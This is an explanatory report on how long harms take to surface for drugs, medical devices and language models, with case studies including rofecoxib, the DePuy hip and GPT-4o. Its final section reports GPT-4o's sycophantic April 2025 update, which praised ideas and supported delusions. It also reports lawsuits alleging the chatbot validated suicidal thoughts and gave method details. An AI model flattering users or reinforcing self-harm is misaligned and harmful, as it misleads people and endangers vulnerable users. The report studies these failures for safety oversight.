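Still, 0.1% was a large group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put it at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. Nairametrics (2026) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 0.1% of whom would be about 800,000 people. OpenAI's percentage refers to daily use, so the 800,000 figure is too high unless nearly everyone who used ChatGPT in a week used it every day.

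According to OpenAI's help page, existing conversations and custom GPTs moved to newer models automatically when OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o. A fall in a version's use inside ChatGPT therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's decisions. Free users lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI shut down the first of the model's three API versions.

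## How long does it take to establish a safety problem with a drug?

In studies of new US drugs, the first formal safety action typically came about two to seven years after approval, depending on which drugs and actions the studies counted. Even two years is longer than the roughly 16 months that a main model version stays available. Drug withdrawals worldwide have taken even longer, and much of that time passes before anyone publishes a report of the harm.

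### What the main studies found

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017, summarised in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They looked for safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications (public notices about a risk). By February 2017, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, with the middle half between 2.5 and 6.0 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

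*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 560 products approved up to 2019 and examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's safety powers had led to earlier action. Among products with an action in their first five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years after. But an analysis of all the actions, adjusted for differences between the products, found no statistically significant change. It estimated that the wait became 60% shorter, with a margin of error from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so the law may have shortened the wait substantially or not at all.

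Boxed warnings tend to come later. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual volumes of a standard US drug reference for changes to 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999. Half of the new boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the 16 withdrawals came within two. A follow-up, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), covered 748 drugs approved up to 2009. The Hospitalist reported that half of all boxed warnings in the follow-up came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years.

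Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked at withdrawals anywhere in the world. They also searched for the earliest published report of the harm that led to each product's withdrawal, which divides the delay into the time from launch to first report and the time from first report to withdrawal.

| Interval | Median, all 462 products | Median, products launched after 1960 |
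|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two medians in a column don't add up to the third, because the product in the middle of one list is rarely in the middle of the others. Times from report to withdrawal also varied widely, with the middle half running from zero to eight years for products launched after 1960. First reports have come sooner for newer drugs, but an early report did not shorten the time from report to withdrawal.

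### Why the medians differ

A broader definition of a safety action gives a shorter delay. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years. These actions included ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label, which 33 of the drugs received, while only six got a new boxed warning. The drugs also reached the market on early evidence, so one would expect more safety problems to emerge afterwards.

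The length of follow-up also affects the result, since a study that stops after five years cannot record a six-year delay. The 1.8 years that Doernberg and colleagues found therefore isn't comparable with the 4.2 years in the earlier study, which followed most products for more than eight years.

All these medians leave out drugs that never had an event. Downing and colleagues recorded a first event for 71 of 222 products. Half of those events had happened by 4.2 years, when only about 16% of the products had had one. After ten years, the estimated share was still only 31%. A drug without an event may be safe, may have a harm that nobody has found, or may have left the market before it had one. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers discontinued 88 of them, often for commercial reasons.

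A formal action also comes later than the signal behind it. The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the US in April 2004. The FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury in January 2006, and the label gained a warning that June, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. A study of label changes would record a delay of 26 months, although the public learned of the problem after 21. For exenatide, a diabetes drug linked to pancreatitis, the label changed after 33 months and the public learned of the problem after 30.

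The signal comes earlier still, and researchers have much less data on its timing. Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya (2020), in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, noted that nobody had systematically measured the time from a first report to a signal. A later study of UK health records, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators for Drug Safety*, found limited information on when harms reached drug labels, and even less on when anyone first noted them. The date of the first published report is only a rough substitute for the date of the signal, because a single case may be too weak to count as a signal.

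### Where the time goes

The delay starts with the small number of people who take a drug before approval. For medicines approved in the European Union from 2011 to 2023, the median was 1,787 people, or 333 for drugs for rare diseases, according to Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new medicines*. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

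1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a group of 1,787 people has a 16% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 30,000 people, and one case is rarely enough for anyone to recognise a pattern.

A popular painkiller can reach 30,000 people quickly, but a drug for a rare disease may never reach that many. Doernberg and colleagues estimated that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first safety action, with a margin of error from about two to 28 times.

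Some harms also take time to develop, however many people take the drug. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, a 2026 editorial, describes a study of cancers reported in people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The median time from starting treatment to the cancer ranged from 0.83 to 7.08 years, depending on the drug. The newer "targeted synthetic" drugs had the shortest times, perhaps partly because few people had yet taken them for long.

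Someone then has to suspect the drug and report it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. Reports that do arrive may be late. Rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can cause severe muscle breakdown. Its label already mentioned this risk, but a statistical signal appeared in US reports only five to seven months after release. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection* estimated that the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction.

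Detection usually means searching a database of reports for combinations that come up too often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)],

where a is the number of reports that link the drug to the harm, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 20 of 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports on other drugs, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4. The method needs no count of how many people took the drug. But it depends on somebody having suspected the drug in the first place, which doctors are less likely to do when the harm is something common, like a heart attack.

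A high ratio can have other causes, so regulators investigate before they act. In the EU, a lead assessor or member state first confirms the signal. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee then decides how urgent it is and assesses the evidence, according to *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*. The committee can close the matter, ask for more data or recommend a regulatory step such as a label change. Collecting more data can take a long time. Among clinical trials that the FDA has ordered companies to run after approval, the completed ones took a median of 690 days to deliver results, and many others were still open.

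The last stage is the FDA's decision. Until the 2007 law, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer and could not impose them if talks failed. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, Doernberg and colleagues suggest that the new power to impose changes, together with deadlines for the talks, could explain why some actions have come sooner since then.

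### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs, but it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. More than 80 million people took it in the 64 months between its approval and its withdrawal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the results of VIGOR, a trial with more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on an older painkiller |
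| February 2001 | FDA staff prepare two reports on possible cardiovascular harm |
| April 2002 | The US label gains information about the cardiovascular risk |
| September 2004 | APPROVe, a trial against placebo, finds more heart attacks and strokes on rofecoxib |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug worldwide |

The first strong evidence came after 13 months, from the VIGOR trial. Interpreting it, gathering more evidence and deciding what to do took the other 51 months. VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, against 0.1% of the naproxen group (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented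 them. The researchers who ran it favoured the second explanation, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

It is still open to argument whether the data available at the time could have settled the question. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) pooled the published and regulatory evidence in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, they found that rofecoxib users had 2.24 times the risk of a heart attack overall, 2.93 times in comparisons with naproxen and 1.04 times in comparisons with placebo. The difference between the naproxen and placebo results fits the naproxen explanation, but it could easily have been chance. The margin of error for the placebo trials ran from 0.34 to 3.12, wide enough to include a tripled risk.

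Placebo trials offered a better test, since naproxen could not have affected their results. A later analysis pooled 30 of them, 21 of which had finished by December 2000. Together, those 21 showed 2.18 times as many deaths and cardiovascular events on rofecoxib as on placebo, according to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*. The ratio fell to 1.35 with data up to June 2001 and was 1.43 by September 2004. The first estimate was evidently unstable, but all three showed more events on rofecoxib.

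European regulators had reviewed rofecoxib's cardiovascular safety several times since 2000. After the withdrawal, the Malta Medicines Authority described the APPROVe trial as the first conclusive evidence. Much of the disagreement about rofecoxib is therefore about how strong evidence must be before a regulator acts. Waiting for a conclusive trial took four years, and millions more people started the drug in that time.

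The APPROVe trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps. It recorded 1.5 heart attacks and strokes per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 on placebo, and the difference took 18 months to become statistically significant, according to *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health*. HealthDay reported that in longer follow-up of the same patients, the relative risk stayed broadly the same over time. This suggests that a trial of 2,587 people needed 18 months to accumulate enough events, rather than that the drug was harmless for the first 18 months.

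Doctors' reports were little help in detecting the problem. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions and found that reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib crossed the threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. About 93% of the 2,422 reports concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after the publicity. The date may be too late, because the search terms listed in the study include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", and the FDA was already examining reports of cardiovascular events in early 2001.

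The same researchers found that a signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks appeared in the health records of 30 million Europeans in the third quarter of 2000. These records capture heart attacks whether or not anyone blames a drug. The method did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and in practice the data would have reached researchers six months to a year late.

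Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried a more careful version with UK records. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not, and asked which group was more likely to be taking the drug at the time. Two years after launch, current use was associated with a 48% higher risk, but the margin of error included the possibility of no effect. After three years the estimate was almost the same, 46%, but it was now clearly above zero because the extra year of data had made it more precise. A second design, which compared each patient's recent use with the same patient's earlier use, found a clear effect after two years.

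Both record studies were done in hindsight, when researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look at. A monitoring system in 2000 would have been checking thousands of combinations of drugs and harms, and would have raised many false alarms.

Merck made the final decision to withdraw Vioxx. On the day of the withdrawal, the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) stated that the agency had not required it.

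### What makes a fast case fast

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, US health authorities recommended pausing its use after six women developed a rare type of blood clot in the brain with a low platelet count. People had received more than 6.8 million doses by then.

Nearly every stage was short. Millions of people received the vaccine within weeks, and symptoms began within about two weeks of the injection. Clots combined with low platelets are so unusual that six cases stood out. Doctors were also watching for them, because European regulators had just investigated the same problem with AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the emergency authorisation required vaccinators to report serious events. A larger trial would hardly have helped. At the reported rate of about one case per million doses, a trial with 9,772 participants, the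 median that Bouwman and colleagues found for vaccines, would have had less than a 1% chance of including even one case.

The final decision took longer than the signal. The authorities lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning. The FDA restricted the vaccine to people without a suitable alternative only in May 2022, more than 14 months after authorising it.

Drugs can also be withdrawn quickly when the harm has already shown up in trials. The FDA approved alosetron for irritable bowel syndrome in February 2000, and it was off the market by November. Lasser and colleagues point out that reports of ischaemic colitis, a dangerous loss of blood flow to the bowel, had emerged before approval.

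### How long regulators plan to watch

US rules require a manufacturer to send the FDA a periodic safety report every three months for the first three years after approval, and once a year after that. The manufacturer must separately report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days.

The 2007 law also required the FDA to prepare its own summary of the reports on each new drug, 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act replaced that fixed schedule with a requirement that the FDA publish its best practices for monitoring new drugs.

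In the EU, the default is a safety report every six months for a product's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular substance. They also place new active substances under additional monitoring, normally for five years. The leaflets for these products carry an inverted black triangle to prompt doctors and patients to report any side effects they suspect.

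Many safety actions come after these periods end. In the study by Downing and colleagues, more than half of the first safety events came after the three years of quarterly US reports would have ended, and a quarter came more than six years after approval, beyond the EU's five years of additional monitoring. Some of the signals behind those late actions will have appeared earlier, during the closer monitoring.

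## How long does it take with a medical device?

Medical devices are a closer comparison for language models than drugs are, because manufacturers revise devices often. In studies of high-risk devices in the US, the median time from approval to recall was 1.9 to 2.6 years, near the short end of the range for drugs. The median for devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) was only 15 months. But faults that develop slowly take much longer to find. Surgeons had used the DePuy ASR hip implant for about four years before a registry showed that it was failing unusually often, and for about seven before the manufacturer recalled it worldwide.

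### Time to the first recall

In a recall, the manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it, for example with new labelling or repaired software. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I, the most serious, means a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious injury or death. The manufacturer almost always decides when to start a recall. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that manufacturers voluntarily started all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

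High-risk devices such as pacemakers need the FDA's premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial. Most moderate-risk devices go through a quicker process called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows, often without a trial, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 high-risk devices approved from 2008 to 2019 until the end of 2021. Manufacturers recalled 97 of them (26%) at least once. The median time to the first recall was 1.9 years, and the middle half of the times ranged from 1.0 to 2.9 years.

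*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) counted only serious recalls among 193 devices approved from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35% of the devices had a serious recall by July 2025, at a median of 2.6 years after approval. The main trials behind these approvals had typically followed patients for only six to nine months.

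As with drugs, the medians leave out products that were never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) used a sample of 28,556 devices to estimate the chance of a recall within nine years. The chance was 32% for high-risk devices and 13% for those with 510(k) clearance. For class I recalls alone, it was about 6% and 1%, respectively.

Manufacturers may recall novel devices sooner. RAPS's *Priority reviews for class III devices* describes a study of 230 high-risk devices, 29 of which received FDA priority review. Manufacturers recalled 62% of those 29, compared with 30% of the others, and recalled them a median of 6.5 months sooner. Rushed reviews probably don't explain this, because Healio's *Certain medical devices with FDA priority review have higher recall rates* (2020) reports that the priority reviews took longer than standard ones.

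Recalls continue after the first few years, however. An FDA review of ten years of recalls found that devices on the market for more than five years had more recalls than newer ones, according to Citeline's *'Paradoxical' FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality*. That can be true even if first recalls tend to come early, because one device can be recalled many times. A heart pump in the 2023 study by Dubin and colleagues had 26 recalls.

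A device can also be recalled without having harmed patients. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists a laser recalled because its console lacked a required danger symbol, and tissue expanders that Allergan recalled in 2019 because their textured surface was associated with a rare cancer. Anyone inspecting the laser can see that the symbol is missing, but recognising the cancer risk required people to fall ill and doctors to connect their illness with the implant.

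Incomplete reporting can delay the discovery of harms from medical devices. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the FDA's count because some companies' reports were late, inaccurate or incomplete.

### The DePuy ASR hip, 2003 to 2010

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold the ASR hip in two versions. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thighbone, and the total hip version replaced it. In both, a metal ball moved against a metal cup. The parts could wear unusually fast, releasing cobalt and chromium that inflamed and damaged the surrounding tissue. Patients then usually needed revision surgery to replace the implant.

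The dates below come mainly from Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Australian surgeons start using the resurfacing version |
| 2004 | They start using the total hip version |
| 2006 | Australia's national joint registry publishes concerns about the resurfacing version |
| 2007 | The registry identifies the resurfacing version as an outlier, with more than twice the revision rate of its competitors |
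| 2008 | The registry identifies both versions as outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both versions in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

The starting dates are uncertain by about a year. The Australian regulator approved the two versions in 2004 and 2005, according to Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*, but the registry recorded operations from 2003 and 2004.

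Before the ASR hip was withdrawn in Australia, 1,167 patients there had received the resurfacing version and 4,410 the total hip version. The 2007 finding was therefore based on fewer than 1,167 resurfacing implants, none of which could have been in place for much more than four years. About 93,000 people worldwide eventually received an ASR hip.

In the registry's later analysis, 10.9% of resurfacing implants needed revision within five years, against 4% of comparable products. For the total hip version, the figures were 9.3% and 3.4%. DePuy started the worldwide recall after unpublished data from the registry of England and Wales showed higher five-year rates, about 12% for the resurfacing version and 13% for the total hip. According to Healio (2010), the risk was highest for women and for implants with heads under 50 mm across.

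The first published concern came about three years after launch, and the worldwide recall followed about four years later. Graves credits the registry's warnings with reducing, but not ending, use of the implant in Australia. One patient who gave evidence to the Parliament of Australia had received the resurfacing version in November 2008, the year after the registry identified it as an outlier.

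The resurfacing version never went on sale in the US. The FDA required a clinical trial, and DePuy submitted its data in late 2007 but withdrew the application in 2009.

### How a registry compares implants

A joint registry records which implant each patient receives and whether the patient later has revision surgery. Unlike a database of suspected drug reactions, it includes patients whose treatment went well, so researchers can calculate how often each implant model fails.

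Patients have their operations at different times, so the registry has to allow for how long each implant has been in place. It does this by counting component years. One implant followed for five years contributes five component years, as do five implants followed for one year each. The revision rate is

100 × number of revisions ÷ total component years.

The Australian registry identifies a device model as a possible outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of the comparison group and the probability of seeing that many revisions by chance is below 5% (Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*).

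Suppose the comparison group has one revision per 100 component years. If 50 patients have had a new model for two years each, the expected number of revisions at that rate is one. Three revisions would be triple the expected number, but there would still be an 8% chance of three or more if the new model were no worse than the others. If 500 patients had 30 revisions over the same two years, the rate would also be triple, but the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million.

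This automatic comparison is the first of three stages that Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025) describe in *Data Resource Profile*. Registry staff then look for other explanations, such as differences between the patients, and a panel of surgeons reviews the result.

A model with 1.9 times the usual revision rate would never meet the first condition, however many patients received it. Whether a model meets that condition also depends on the comparison group. If several similar products share a fault, they raise the group's rate, which makes each one harder to identify. The ASR's faults raised the question of whether all metal-on-metal hips had similar problems, and Graves noted growing evidence that some others were also doing worse than hips made of other materials.

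More patients can make up for a short follow-up only if the risk stays constant over time. Following 1,000 hips for one year provides as many component years as following 200 for five, but it can't reveal wear that causes trouble in the fourth year. Revisions soon after surgery are often for infection or dislocation, which can happen with any implant. *Cumulative risk of revision after primary total hip arthroplasty in registries internationally* found that differences between implant combinations appeared particularly from five years on.

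The ASR total hip fits this pattern. Its revision rate was 9.3% at five years in the registry's analysis, but 13.6% at six years in the newer data that Graves reported. The recall may have caused some of the increase, since worried patients and their surgeons would have been looking for problems.

### How long regulators require surveillance

Section 522 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order manufacturers to monitor certain devices after they go on sale, including implants meant to stay in the body for more than a year. The FDA can normally require up to 36 months of surveillance. A 36-month study that began when surgeons first used the ASR in 2003 would have ended in 2006, before the registry identified it as an outlier.

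The FDA can also make approval conditional on further studies. Among the devices Mooghali and colleagues studied, 40% of those with such a condition had a serious recall, compared with 23% of the rest. This may be because the studies uncovered faults, or because the FDA required them for devices it was already worried about.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to update safety reports throughout a device's lifetime, at least once a year for the two highest risk classes, III and IIb, and at least every two years for class IIa. For class I, the lowest risk class, they update a simpler report when necessary. (Class I is the lowest-risk EU device class, but a US class I recall is the most serious kind.) The rules are under revision, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes plans that would give manufacturers more scope to demonstrate safety without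 clinical data.

A reporting schedule's usefulness depends on the evidence in the reports. According to MedTech Dive, a study of 157 heart devices with class I recalls from 2013 to 2022 found that manufacturers had seldom tested them in patients before or after they reached the market.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices help doctors interpret scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of them with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices with 510(k) clearance.

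The 43% is a share of recalls, so a device with ten recalls counts ten times. Lee and colleagues also used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the share of devices that had not yet been recalled.

| Years since clearance | Devices with no recall | First recalls since the previous row, as a share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 1.7% |

About 41% of the first recalls expected within five years came in the first year (3.4 ÷ 8.2). The yearly rate fell by about half over the next two years and by about half again over the following two. A few devices with many recalls do not explain the early concentration.

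Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall, with the middle half between 263 and 1,092 days. The median is about a month shorter than the typical service life of a main language model. It is based only on the 43 devices out of 903 that had been recalled, so recently authorised devices are counted only if they were recalled quickly.

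Ren and colleagues reanalysed recalls that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) had already collected for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and both studies started from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. Ren and colleagues' result therefore does not independently confirm the 2025 result.

Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but for only 2.1% of standalone software products. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 were standalone software, which is too few to estimate reliably how quickly purely software faults appear.

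### Do software faults surface sooner?

Some software faults probably surface sooner than faults in an implant because they don't depend on a part wearing out. A program that measures an organ incorrectly can make the same mistake in every hospital on its first day of use, and a doctor can check its measurement against the scan. In the study by Lee and colleagues, diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls.

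Limited testing before launch may also contribute to the early recalls, because it leaves simple faults for customers to find. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, though other differences between the devices could explain part of that gap.

But recall records are poorly suited to finding delayed harm from software. If a program misses a small tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer years later, and the doctor who diagnoses it may not know which program or version read the earlier scan, so nobody would report the program. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching problem report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice in 18 European countries. Manufacturers may have found many of those faults themselves, but a missed cancer is harder for them to find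 than an incorrect measurement.

The fall in recalls after the first year could therefore mean that the devices have few faults left, or that nobody is in a position to notice the ones that remain. Manufacturers can also fix software with updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those. The evidence supports only the conclusion that faults which lead to recalls often surface early. Finding out whether there are harms that take longer to appear would require something like a hip registry that records which software version assessed each patient and what happened to the patient afterwards.

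### Product generations and follow-up

Device makers often change their products faster than long-term evidence can accumulate. Dubin and colleagues found that the FDA approved a median of 2.5 modifications per high-risk device each year. Two-thirds of the modifications changed manufacturing processes, such as sterilisation, and 15% changed design or components. They also cite an analysis of England's health service in which 45% of the total hip replacement brands on sale had been on the market for less than three years. Those brands could not yet have five-year results from routine use, although their age at that point does not show how long they would eventually stay on sale.

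Modifications also make the time to a recall harder to interpret. The FDA lists a recall under the device's original approval, even if a later change caused the fault. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the market as a modification of a device approved in the mid-1990s. Medtronic recalled it in 2007 because the wires were failing at a high rate. Counting from the original approval would give a delay of more than ten years, much of it before the faulty version existed.

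Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The modifications may introduce faults, but widely used devices may also be modified more often and receive more complaints.

Follow-up on an implant can continue after sales stop. The six-year revision rates for DePuy's ASR hip implant came out in 2011, after the company had withdrawn it, because thousands of patients still had the implant and the registry was still recording their operations.

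## How soon has evidence of harm from language models appeared?

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o within five days, after users complained. Allegations that the model had contributed to deaths took much longer to become public. The first wrongful-death suit was filed 15 months after GPT-4o launched, just after OpenAI had replaced it as ChatGPT's default model. State attorneys general began suing only after OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT. Research on a model can also be published after the model is no longer in service.

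### GPT-4o from launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it soon became the default for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, VentureBeat reported. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, so many paying customers asked for it back that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later said that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

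The table sets the main public evidence of harm, much of it still only alleged, against that history.

| Date | Evidence | Days since launch | Who could still use GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI recognises that an update has gone wrong | 349 | Everyone, as ChatGPT's default |
| 26 August 2025 | First wrongful-death suit against OpenAI | 470 | ChatGPT subscribers and API customers |
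| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits | 542 | ChatGPT subscribers and API customers |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues | 749 | API customers |
| 12 June 2026 | 42 states issue a subpoena | 760 | API customers |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue | 884 | API customers |

Only the first of these appeared while GPT-4o was in wide use. By the time of the 2025 lawsuits, free users could no longer choose the model. Few subscribers were probably still using it, although the 0.1% figure dates from January 2026 and use may have been higher in the autumn. All the state actions came after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but before it had shut down any of the model's three dated API versions.

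### The update that lasted five days

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could affect users' mental health and encourage risky behaviour.

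OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it could see from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Free users had that version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

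OpenAI traced the fault to how it had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer wins. If users' ratings make up 40% of the total, the scores become

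honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72,

and training now favours flattery, although nobody has changed what the main signal rewards.

The same bias weakened the tests before launch. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the existing version, and the results looked good because people liked the new model's answers. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a launch focused on people trying to misuse the model.

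Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed before launch that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its metrics were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision. The first warning about alosetron, a bowel drug that left the market within months of approval, also came before release.

Several things made this fault quick to find once the update was out. It affected ordinary conversations, so a very large number of people met it on the first day. Many of them had used the previous version that same week and could compare the two. A single answer could be enough to show the problem, and people could post it online for others to check. OpenAI also had three advantages that a hip implant manufacturer lacks: it had the usage data, controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT, and could go back to the old version.

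### Harms that surfaced through deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, according to a lawsuit his parents filed on 26 August. They allege that the chatbot validated suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports. They also allege that the product was defectively designed and fostered psychological dependence, according to Hendrix (2025).

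Raine died 333 days after GPT-4o's launch, and the suit came 137 days later, 470 days after launch. Legal preparation accounts for less than a third of that delay. The rest is the time it took for someone to use the model in this way for months and die, and for relatives to connect the death to the model.

Another company's product had provided an earlier warning. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had faced a similar suit the previous autumn, when GPT-4o had been out for about six months. The clotting problem with AstraZeneca's vaccine had alerted doctors to look for the same problem with Johnson & Johnson's. A lawsuit about one chatbot could likewise alert people to look for similar harm from others, but only if somebody is collecting reports about them.

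The seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. On the day they sued, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", according to VentureBeat. Roon argued that training on human feedback had made the model prone to reinforcing delusions. This was six months after OpenAI rolled back the April update, so at least one person at the company thought the problem went beyond that update.

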